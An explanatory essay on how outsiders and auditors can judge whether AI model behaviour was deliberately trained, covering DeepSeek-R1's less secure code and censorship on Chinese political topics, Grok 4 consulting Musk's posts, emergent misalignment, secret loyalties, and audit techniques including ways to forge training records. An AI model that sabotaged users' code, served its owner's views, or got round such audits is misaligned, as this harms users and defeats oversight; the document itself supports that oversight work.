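In 2025, outsiders found two AI models whose behaviour seemed to serve someone's political interests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups the Chinese government dislikes. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Nobody outside the two companies had the kind of records that let OpenAI trace its models' mentions of goblins to a training reward, so outsiders had to judge whether the behaviour was deliberate from the behaviour itself and the circumstances.

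### DeepSeek's insecure code

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, one of which said that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. A language model then graded the code's security. In a check on 85 responses, it was 91 per cent accurate at identifying code that a human grader considered vulnerable.

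The additions to the system prompt were irrelevant to the tasks. Without them, 19 per cent of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent. R1's code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

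Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its worst results, because it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other mentions of Tibet. The Tibet figure is weaker than it looks. Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 responses, so the Tibet rate of 27.2 per cent represents 68 vulnerable responses. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays CrowdStrike figures from the Washington Post, gives a rate of 22.8 per cent for industrial control systems in general. If both figures come from the same experiment, that is 57 vulnerable responses, and the difference of 11 could easily arise by chance. CrowdStrike's broader finding may rest on results pooled across many prompts, which would make it much firmer.

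The highest rate Tom's Hardware reports is 42.1 per cent, for code requested on behalf of Islamic State. A plan to sabotage China's enemies could explain that, but so could a tendency to write worse code for any group the training text describes as dangerous.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have added training on political subjects. R1 could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things in general, and that association may have led it to write bad code. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. The Washington Post also considered deliberate sabotage, extra effort to win American customers, and a shortage of training material from places like Tibet as possible explanations.

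Some accounts were less careful. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief on the study from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, attributes the flaws to DeepSeek's biases on the grounds that the flaws appeared only after the model had finished reasoning. CrowdStrike's report describes such a late change in R1's refusals, not in its insecure code.

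### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike's suggested explanation is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on only insecure code. When they asked the model about subjects other than programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

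Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with rewards a model could earn by cheating, and even with harmless data such as statements of fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned to imitate. Others attribute the effect to the intentions implied by the training data, or to the training process itself.

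In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that a villainous character explains emergent misalignment. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data in the model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned the answers would be after it. A developer may therefore be able to foresee such a side effect, even if it never wanted it.

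The theory fits DeepSeek only loosely. Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and got hostile opinions, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training led to insecure code. A prompt that mentions Tibet is probably closer to political training data than one that does not, which would explain why particular words matter. But Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Training on the rewritten examples produced 52.5 per cent less misalignment on average. An effect that depends so much on format may not carry over well from political questions to programming tasks.

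Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at its job, and poor performance is easy to mistake for malice. Domingues and colleagues therefore compare most of their misaligned models with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers. The equivalent for R1 would be a copy trained without the political examples, if its training included any. Only DeepSeek has the records needed to make that copy.

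### Refusals that fit a written rule

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. It sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to help. There is much better evidence that DeepSeek wanted its model to avoid certain political subjects.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but that three models from other developers had not flagged as unsafe. They then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. In most of its censored answers to the original prompts, R1 skipped the reasoning and gave a stock passage favourable to China. R1 is unlikely to have learned such a uniform response from ordinary web text.

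A small set of training examples could have caused the censorship. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples for another model, which then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The model also began to censor other Chinese political topics. So even if a developer deliberately trains a model to refuse, some of its refusals may be accidental.

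In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36 per cent of the time, and no American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. The training text could explain part of the gap, because censorship has removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. But the language of the question made much less difference than the model's country of origin. The gap also shrank on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or general caution can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

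TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a Chinese technical document that predates DeepSeek's R1, calls for developers to correct safety problems through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and includes a section on test questions that a model should refuse. A later national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists DeepSeek among the organisations that drafted it. The standard requires refusal tests on separatism and harm to the national image, but also says that models should answer ordinary questions about China's political system and history. It took effect ten months after R1's release, so it cannot have been the reason for R1's behaviour.

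None of this gives DeepSeek a reason to want insecure code. The two behaviours can also occur separately. Naseh and colleagues found that the smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3 per cent of the 10,030 prompts, but CrowdStrike found that the code flaw was often worse in the one it tested. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* treats the refusals and the insecure code as one behaviour when it says "DeepSeek knew. It built it. It shipped it", though that may well be true of the refusals.

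### Grok and Musk's posts

On 11 July 2025, two days after xAI introduced Grok 4, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer about whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians (Willison 2025, *Grok*). Grok searched X, Elon Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched more broadly and produced a table of arguments for each side.

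The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that other users saw Grok 4 search for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not on the best type of mango.

Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides on controversial questions. Willison guessed that xAI had not intended Grok to consult Musk's opinions. The model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for its own opinion, it may have looked for Musk's.

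xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Two days earlier xAI had added a note to the system prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". It now added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

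The searches and the prompts support this account of what Grok was doing, but they don't show why it had learned to treat the company's opinion as its own. xAI might never have rewarded agreement with Musk, or it might have done so without mentioning him in the system prompt. As The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* pointed out at the time, xAI had not published a system card, the technical summary that usually accompanies a new model. Outsiders also couldn't check whether xAI fixed the underlying model, because a prompt can suppress a habit that remains in the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot separate what a closed model has learned from the filters its developer has put around it.

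### What would point to a deliberate choice?

Investigators can look for six kinds of evidence, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Why it suggests a deliberate choice | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour favours or harms one person or group | A general fault would usually affect others too | The model may have picked up an association by accident, or the testers may have tried only a few names |
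| The developer benefits | It had a motive | Accidents can be profitable, as flattery may be |
| The developer made a special data set or reward | Somebody spent time and money on it | It may have had another purpose, like the reward behind OpenAI's goblins |
| The behaviour continues after the developer learns of it | The developer could have removed it | The fault may be hard to fix, and a quick fix may only be a response to bad publicity |
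| The developer hides information | People conceal what they expect others to punish | Companies keep most training details secret anyway, and they also hide embarrassing accidents |
| Rival models do not behave this way | Common data and methods do not seem to produce it | Rivals may have used different data, or may have noticed and corrected the same accident |

The first item matters most to people who worry about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that the focus on one beneficiary distinguishes secret loyalties from emergent misalignment and gives defenders something to look for. This focus is less helpful as evidence in Grok's case, because if a model learns by accident to look up its company's opinion, the company's famous owner is the obvious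 person to search for.

Comparison with rivals can also make deliberate behaviour look accidental. CAISI, the U.S. government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as a later version of R1. Similar training text could explain this, but the companies were also subject to the same law, and each may have complied with it on purpose.

Most of the table is empty for R1's insecure code. The flaw is somewhat specific, but DeepSeek would lose customers if it became known for insecure code, and nobody has found a data set or reward designed to produce the flaw. According to FDD, Western models' code also got slightly worse when the same words were in the prompt.

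### What the odds depend on

These kinds of evidence can differ greatly in weight, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shopping assistant keeps recommending its developer's own headphones. Before looking at the evidence, an auditor thinks one developer in ten would train this deliberately, so the odds that it is deliberate are 1 to 9. The behaviour is only three times as likely if the developer intended it (say, 90 per cent against 30), because a model can easily learn to favour a product from its training text. Seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent.

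The auditor then finds a term in the reward code that adds points whenever an answer names the headphones. If such a term is forty times as likely when the behaviour is deliberate as when it is accidental, the odds that the behaviour is deliberate become 120 to 9, a probability of about 93 per cent.

| Prior odds | Likelihood ratio for the behaviour | Likelihood ratio for the reward term | Probability after the behaviour | Probability after both |
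|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 3 | 40 | 25% | 93% |
| 1 to 99 | 3 | 40 | 3% | 55% |
| 1 to 1 | 3 | 40 | 75% | 99% |
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 40 | 10% | 82% |
| 1 to 9 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 57% |

Dropping the behaviour from the calculation only lowers the final figure from 93 to 82 per cent, so the conclusion depends mostly on the reward term and the prior.

The ratio of forty could come from an estimate that 80 per cent of developers with the aim would write such a term, compared with 2 per cent of those without it. But a developer without the aim might reward mentions of its headphones so that the assistant can answer customers' questions about them. If 20 per cent of developers without the aim did that, the ratio would be only four.

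The auditor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that 80 per cent of deliberate developers and 2 per cent of innocent ones have such a term, and that it always produces the recommendations. Among assistants that make the recommendations, the term is then present in 80 of every 90 deliberate cases, or 89 per cent, and in 2 of every 30 innocent ones, or nearly 7 per cent. The ratio for the term is therefore about 13 instead of 40, and the final probability is 82 per cent.

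The prior is harder to defend with data. It depends on what the auditor already believes about the developer's aims and competence, and the auditor can't separate those two using behaviour alone. It should also account for how the case was found. If researchers test hundreds of models and report the strangest result, a strange result is less surprising than it would be in a model chosen at random.

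### Why harmful accidents look deliberate

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad than when it is good. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked people about a company chairman who approves a new programme because it will make money. He is told that it will also harm the environment, and says he does not care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme will instead help the environment and he is equally indifferent, most say he helped it unintentionally.

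The result has replicated well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two successful replications from 2018. In the larger one, Many Labs 2, the two versions differed by 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in the original. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of research on blame, reports that people are also more likely to judge that the chairman who does harm knew about the effect and favoured it, although the two chairmen know and care equally.

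Researchers agree less about what the result means. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes judgements about harm to emotion and judgements about help to people's sense of what usually happens. McGuire (2014) suspects that the effect is an artefact of asking about imaginary cases. Another possible explanation is that the ordinary word "intentionally" covers harm that somebody knowingly accepts. Under the counterfactual tests of intention, the chairman did not intend the harm, because he would have approved the programme even if the harm were going to happen whatever he decided.

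Whatever the explanation, investigators should expect to err mainly towards finding intent, because they seldom investigate pleasant surprises. If indignation led the auditor of the shopping assistant to treat the recommendations as nine times as likely with a deliberate plan as without one, instead of three times, the first probability would rise from 25 to 50 per cent. One check is to imagine the opposite result. If R1 had written unusually secure code for Tibet, few people would have concluded that DeepSeek intended to protect Tibetans.

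### Denials and self-descriptions

A developer's denial should hardly change the estimated probability of guilt, because guilty and innocent developers both have reasons to issue one. If 99 per cent of innocent developers and 95 per cent of guilty ones would deny an accusation, a denial lowers the probability of guilt from 25 per cent to about 24. DeepSeek's failure to answer the Washington Post is similarly uninformative. xAI's statement deserves more weight than a bare denial because it described a mechanism that users could compare with Grok's searches. However, users could not check the statement's claim about what the company wanted.

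A model's own account of its training is not reliable evidence of what its developers intended. Training changes a model's weights without leaving it a record of the data and rewards involved, so when asked how it was trained, it produces a plausible answer from whatever it has learned or can look up. That may include news stories speculating about the behaviour in question. Grok could repeat its system prompt because the prompt was in its context, but it had no access to its reward code.

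A model's description of its own rules may not match its behaviour. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers listed national leaders, medical advice and anything that breaks Chinese law among the topics that were off limits. Yet when Naseh and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model of that size their 10,030 sensitive prompts, it censored only 0.15 per cent of them.

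Developers can also change how a model describes itself. In the same week that xAI told Grok to stop relying on Musk's beliefs, it added an instruction for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. The instruction, quoted by Willison, was to distrust outside sources and "represent the identity you already know".

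## What should an auditor ask for, and what would each item prove?

An auditor who can request internal records may do better than the outsiders who examined DeepSeek and Grok, but first needs to work out what has to be proved. An accusation such as "this company made its chatbot favour one party" combines several claims, and good evidence for one may be useless for another.

### From behaviour to approval

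| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does X | Tests of the released version against criteria fixed in advance, with a comparison that isolates X | X disappears in fresh tests, or appears equally in the comparison |
| Training caused X | Versions from before and after each stage, and a repeat of the suspected step without the suspected ingredient | X was there before the step, or comes from the system prompt |
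| Someone chose a step in order to get X | Records from before the choice that show what people expected from it and which options they turned down | The same people would have chosen the step without X, for example because it was cheaper and nobody had thought of X |
| The organisation approved it | Proof that somebody with authority knew the purpose and let the step go ahead | The people in charge received a different explanation, or refused and somebody went round them |

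OpenAI's records of its models' goblins supported only the first two claims. At Volkswagen, investigators eventually had evidence for the equivalent of all four.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A team might try to train a model to favour one party and fail, while the web pages used for pretraining produce the same slant by accident. Or a slant might arise by accident in March, and managers who discover it in May might keep it because it pleases an investor. From May the company intends to keep the slant, although nobody intended to create it. An auditor should therefore attach a date to each claim.

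### What to request

Statutory document lists cover some of the useful records and omit others, so an auditor needs a list built around the claims.

| Item | What it can show | How it may be missing or staged | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour specification, with dated versions | What the developer told the public the model should do | Staff wrote it for publicity, or revised it after a complaint | Archived copies; the instructions raters received |
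| System prompts, past and present | What somebody told the model to do | The company supplies a clean version, or a separate filter does the work | Answers from the public service on the same dates |
| Data sources and filters | What the team added and removed | The description is vague; the filter code survives but its list of banned sites does not | Samples of the data; what the filter removes when the auditor runs it |
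| Labelling instructions | What the developer wanted raters to reward | Supervisors gave the real instructions in calls or chat | Contractors' copies; answers that reviewers sent back |
| Preference data | What raters actually preferred | Staff deleted the ratings they rejected | The labelling instructions; the raw ratings |
| Reward models and reward code | What training rewarded | The developer supplies a later version, or omits how it combined several rewards | Scores saved during training |
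| Intermediate versions | When X appeared | Staff saved too few, or deleted them to free storage | Dates of changes to data and rewards |
| Experiment logs | What the team tried and measured before choosing | Someone deleted runs or gave them uninformative names | Records of chip use |
| Rejected options | What else the team could have done, and why it didn't | Someone invents the alternatives afterwards | Tests and cost estimates from the time |
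| Release decisions | Who approved the model and what they had seen | Minutes leave out the discussion | Test results available on that date |
| Internal messages | What people expected and wanted | Automatic deletion; conversations held by phone; messages written for an auditor to find | Other recipients' copies; the times of code changes |
| Interviews | Reasons nobody wrote down | Rehearsed or mistaken accounts; former staff who will not talk | Other witnesses, questioned separately; documents from the time |

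Vague records are a common problem. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gives OpenAI a 0 for explaining how it acquired the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had said the data included public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. That could describe the training data of nearly any large model, and it would not help an auditor find out whether anyone had favoured particular newspapers.

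If an auditor asks for "experiments relevant to political bias", the developer decides what is relevant. It is safer to ask for an index of every experiment between two dates and then choose from it. Records of computing use can expose gaps in the index. If they show that 900 training jobs ran in March and the index accounts for 860, the auditor can ask about the other 40.

Records of early predictions and rejected options are usually the most valuable evidence for the claim about purpose. A published specification is much weaker evidence, since a company with a hidden aim would publish much the same document as a company without one. But a gap between the specification and the labelling instructions is worth investigating, because people wrote both documents and the difference may reflect what they intended.

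### Are the records genuine, and do they belong to this model?

A developer under investigation has a motive to alter its files. An auditor can detect changes with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a developer deposits hashes of its data, reward code and labelling instructions with an outsider before training, the outsider learns nothing about their contents, but an auditor can later check that nobody has altered them. A hash made after a complaint can only show that nobody has changed the files since that day.

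*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists six kinds of record for a developer to sign and tie to the hash of the finished model: data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and run logs. This would let an auditor detect whether the developer had supplied records from a different model. The list leaves out labelling instructions and the reasons for decisions, though a developer could hash those too.

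Matching hashes do not prove that training really used the data. To check that, an auditor has to repeat some of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) rules out repeating all of it, because that would cost as much as the original run and the developer would probably not reveal its data and weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had proposed saving the model at intervals so that a checker could re-run selected segments. A recent version of this idea, described by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, works as follows:

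1. The developer hashes the data, settings and state of the model at every step, and saves full copies at intervals.
2. When training ends, the developer seals the whole chain of hashes.
3. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones to make honest.
4. The auditor loads the nearest earlier copy, repeats the training up to the chosen step, and compares the result with the record.

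If k of N steps are false and the auditor selects s of them, the chance of selecting at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. With 10 steps selected out of 200, the chance is 5 per cent if one step is false and about 41 per cent if ten are. An auditor who wanted a 90 per cent chance of selecting a single false step would have to choose 180 of the 200. Small samples are therefore poor at finding a trick that needs only a few examples, but they could work well against a slant that came from undeclared data spread over thousands of steps.

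An auditor can save time by concentrating on training steps with unusual figures. Xia and colleagues compared this approach with random selection, setting their audits to have a 90 per cent chance of selecting an altered step. It took 49 and 67 per cent less time in two tests where the altered steps had the wrong learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. It took 38 per cent longer when the altered steps were skipped updates that looked normal.

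An honest re-run of a step can also end with slightly different weights, because different chips add numbers in different orders. The order affects the result because computers round as they add. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Early methods allowed for this by accepting small differences, which a cheat can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes altering the data until each step barely changes the weights, so that a false record stays within the tolerance. A forger might even produce two passing records for one model, each with different data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the model would then seem both to have trained on certain examples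 and not to have trained on them.

The company Gensyn removed the tolerance by forcing every machine to add in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model for which anyone can repeat any step of pretraining on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. The model has only 1.6 billion parameters, and they put the cost at about five times that of normal training. The released run also hashed the model at every step, which by their figures made it nearly seven times slower.

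Two approaches need less computation but have other weaknesses. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), which introduced the term "proof-of-training-data", uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. An auditor can check whether each saved version does this for the data it has supposedly just seen. But according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a model can pass even if the developer also used undeclared data. Liu and Sharma's own method takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step and re-runs a few steps at random. It can certify that a particular text was or was not in the training data, and it added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory on a model with 2 billion parameters. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised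 program running on its own machines.

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a statement about its data without showing the data to anyone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the data produced the weights, and then performs calculations on them for an auditor, such as counting the training documents that came from a party's website. Proving how a model was trained is still much harder than proving that it gave a certain answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it bases the estimates on separate operations run on artificial data, with one 512-token text at a time.

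Another kind of proof certifies one property of training without checking every step. In an example from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the developer proves that a saved version of the model reaches a claimed value of the training objective on inputs the auditor picks, and the work required does not grow with the length of training. This would confirm the model's score on that objective, but training on a different objective could have produced a similar score.

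All of these methods check whether the declared training took place. Xia and colleagues' audit does not cover harmful data that the developer honestly declared, so a company that recorded its use of slanted data would pass. People who read a training set often fail to predict what a model will learn from it, so Donaghy and colleagues claim too much when they write that replay lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

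An auditor cannot re-run a meeting to verify its minutes, and so has to authenticate messages and minutes by older methods, such as checking for anachronisms and obtaining copies from several recipients or from backups.

### How much access do auditors get?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed current proposal. Its contributors work at universities, policy institutes and organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The testing organisations could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, each adding to the access auditors get at the level below.

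| Level | Length and rough cost | Access most relevant to intent | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface; written statements; interviews with key staff about governance | Any intentional concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs; some training data; records of decisions; interviews across several departments | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training runs |
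| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; interviews with all relevant staff; internal messages about safety and security | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. Level 2 could support claims about behaviour and often about cause. But its auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and anyone who alleges hidden intent disputes that assumption. Auditors gain access to internal messages only at level 3, and only if the messages concern safety or security.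 The proposal's four risk categories include "unintended" model behaviour but not harmful behaviour that the developer wanted.

In practice, auditors get narrower access. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. A letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

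Apollo's pilot comes closest to an audit of training. Six Apollo staff are to spend four months at OpenAI investigating, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to undermine human control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). That question presupposes that the developer meant well. Still, OpenAI promised them conversations with researchers, relevant training data, and records of changes to training, all of which an auditor of intent would want.

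The restrictions on OpenAI's assessors would hurt an inquiry into intent more than most. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

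In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research called this a mischaracterisation and said discussions were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

More audits are likely soon. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

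### Reasons for refusing, and replies

Developers object that audits expose trade secrets, a reasonable concern since a reward formula could be valuable to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic both cited confidentiality in seeking some control over what auditors could publish, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, relaying a Reuters investigation. But an auditor can read a document without publishing it. Company takeovers often use "clean teams", people who see confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest.

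Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI shows how a compromise might work. OpenAI can request redactions, but the oversight committee of its foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected the assessment's conclusions, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

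The security objection is strongest for weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Auditors can work on the company's premises, on monitored devices that cannot copy files out. Brundage and colleagues also mention testing software that hides the model from the tester and the test from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small systems. Many records that matter for intent, such as labelling instructions and meeting minutes, pose much less risk than weights.

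Companies may also claim legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with their lawyers. In the United States, voluntarily showing a privileged document to an outsider can forfeit the protection, so a refusal may be justified. But privilege covers only the communication, not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer's reasons for choosing a reward do not become privileged because she explained them to a lawyer. The auditor can still interview her about them, and can ask the company for a list of the withheld documents with their dates, authors and recipients.

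Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for large ones, which may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. An auditor can limit the cost by starting with cheap requests and asking the developer to repeat training only if the earlier evidence justifies it.

If a company refuses a request without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as in other kinds of audit. That inference should usually be weak when the claim is about intent, because innocent companies also keep their messages private. It is often fairer to report that the question remains open and explain which refusal left it open.

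### An audit of an alleged political slant

Suppose critics accuse a company of secretly training its chatbot to favour the Blue Party over the Red Party. The results in the plan below are invented.

1. **Define the slant and test for it.** Before testing, the auditor records the method and the threshold for a positive result. She writes 2,000 pairs of requests to assess a fictional politician, identical except for the party. Readers see each pair of answers with the party names hidden and pick the more favourable one. They pick the Blue politician's answer in 1,160 pairs, or 58 per cent, which is about seven standard errors above an even split.
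2. **Find the stage that introduced it.** The result is the same without the system prompt. A version saved before reinforcement learning favours Blue in only 51 per cent of pairs. The auditor checks the saved versions against hashes deposited during training and re-runs a random sample of steps.
3. **Isolate the cause.** The reward code includes a bonus for citing websites on an approved list. The company repeats the reinforcement learning three times with the bonus and three times without it, under supervision. The average is 58 per cent with the bonus and 52 per cent without it.
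4. **Look for the purpose.** The experiment log shows that an engineer compared two lists of websites and chose the shorter one. It scored one point higher for factual accuracy, but her results page also showed that it made answers more favourable to Blue. She had told a colleague that it "fixes the Red problem". In an interview, she says she meant false claims that the chatbot had copied from some Red-leaning sites, and the auditor finds two earlier bug reports about such claims.
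5. **Trace the approval.** The minutes of the release meeting mention the gain in accuracy and not the slant. The company refuses to provide two managers' messages, citing confidentiality.

Because people tend to see bad results as deliberate, a second investigator should read the documents from the last two steps without knowing the test results. The company should be able to correct factual errors in the draft and have its objections included in the report. The final version should state the level of assurance, what the audit left out, and any redactions that affected its conclusions. It should also give a separate confidence for each claim, using the same kind of odds calculation as in the shopping assistant case.

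| Claim | Confidence | Main reasons | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot favours Blue politicians in matched requests | 99% | A large, blind test with criteria fixed in advance | A second team fails to reproduce the result |
| The bonus for approved websites caused most of the slant | 90% | The slant appeared at that stage and nearly vanished without the bonus | Further repeats in which it survives |
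| The engineer chose the shorter list in order to favour Blue | 40% | She saw the slant and wrote an ambiguous message, but the list was also more accurate | Messages showing why she began looking for a new list |
| The company approved that aim | 10% | Nothing in the release records suggests that managers knew of it | The two managers' messages |

Each figure allows for the chance that an earlier claim is wrong. If the bonus caused the slant, the auditor thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the engineer wanted it, so the overall chance is 45 per cent of 90 per cent, or about 40 per cent. If she did want it, the auditor puts the chance that managers approved at one in four. Without the managers' messages, that estimate is little more than a guess, and the auditor should say so beside the figure in the report.
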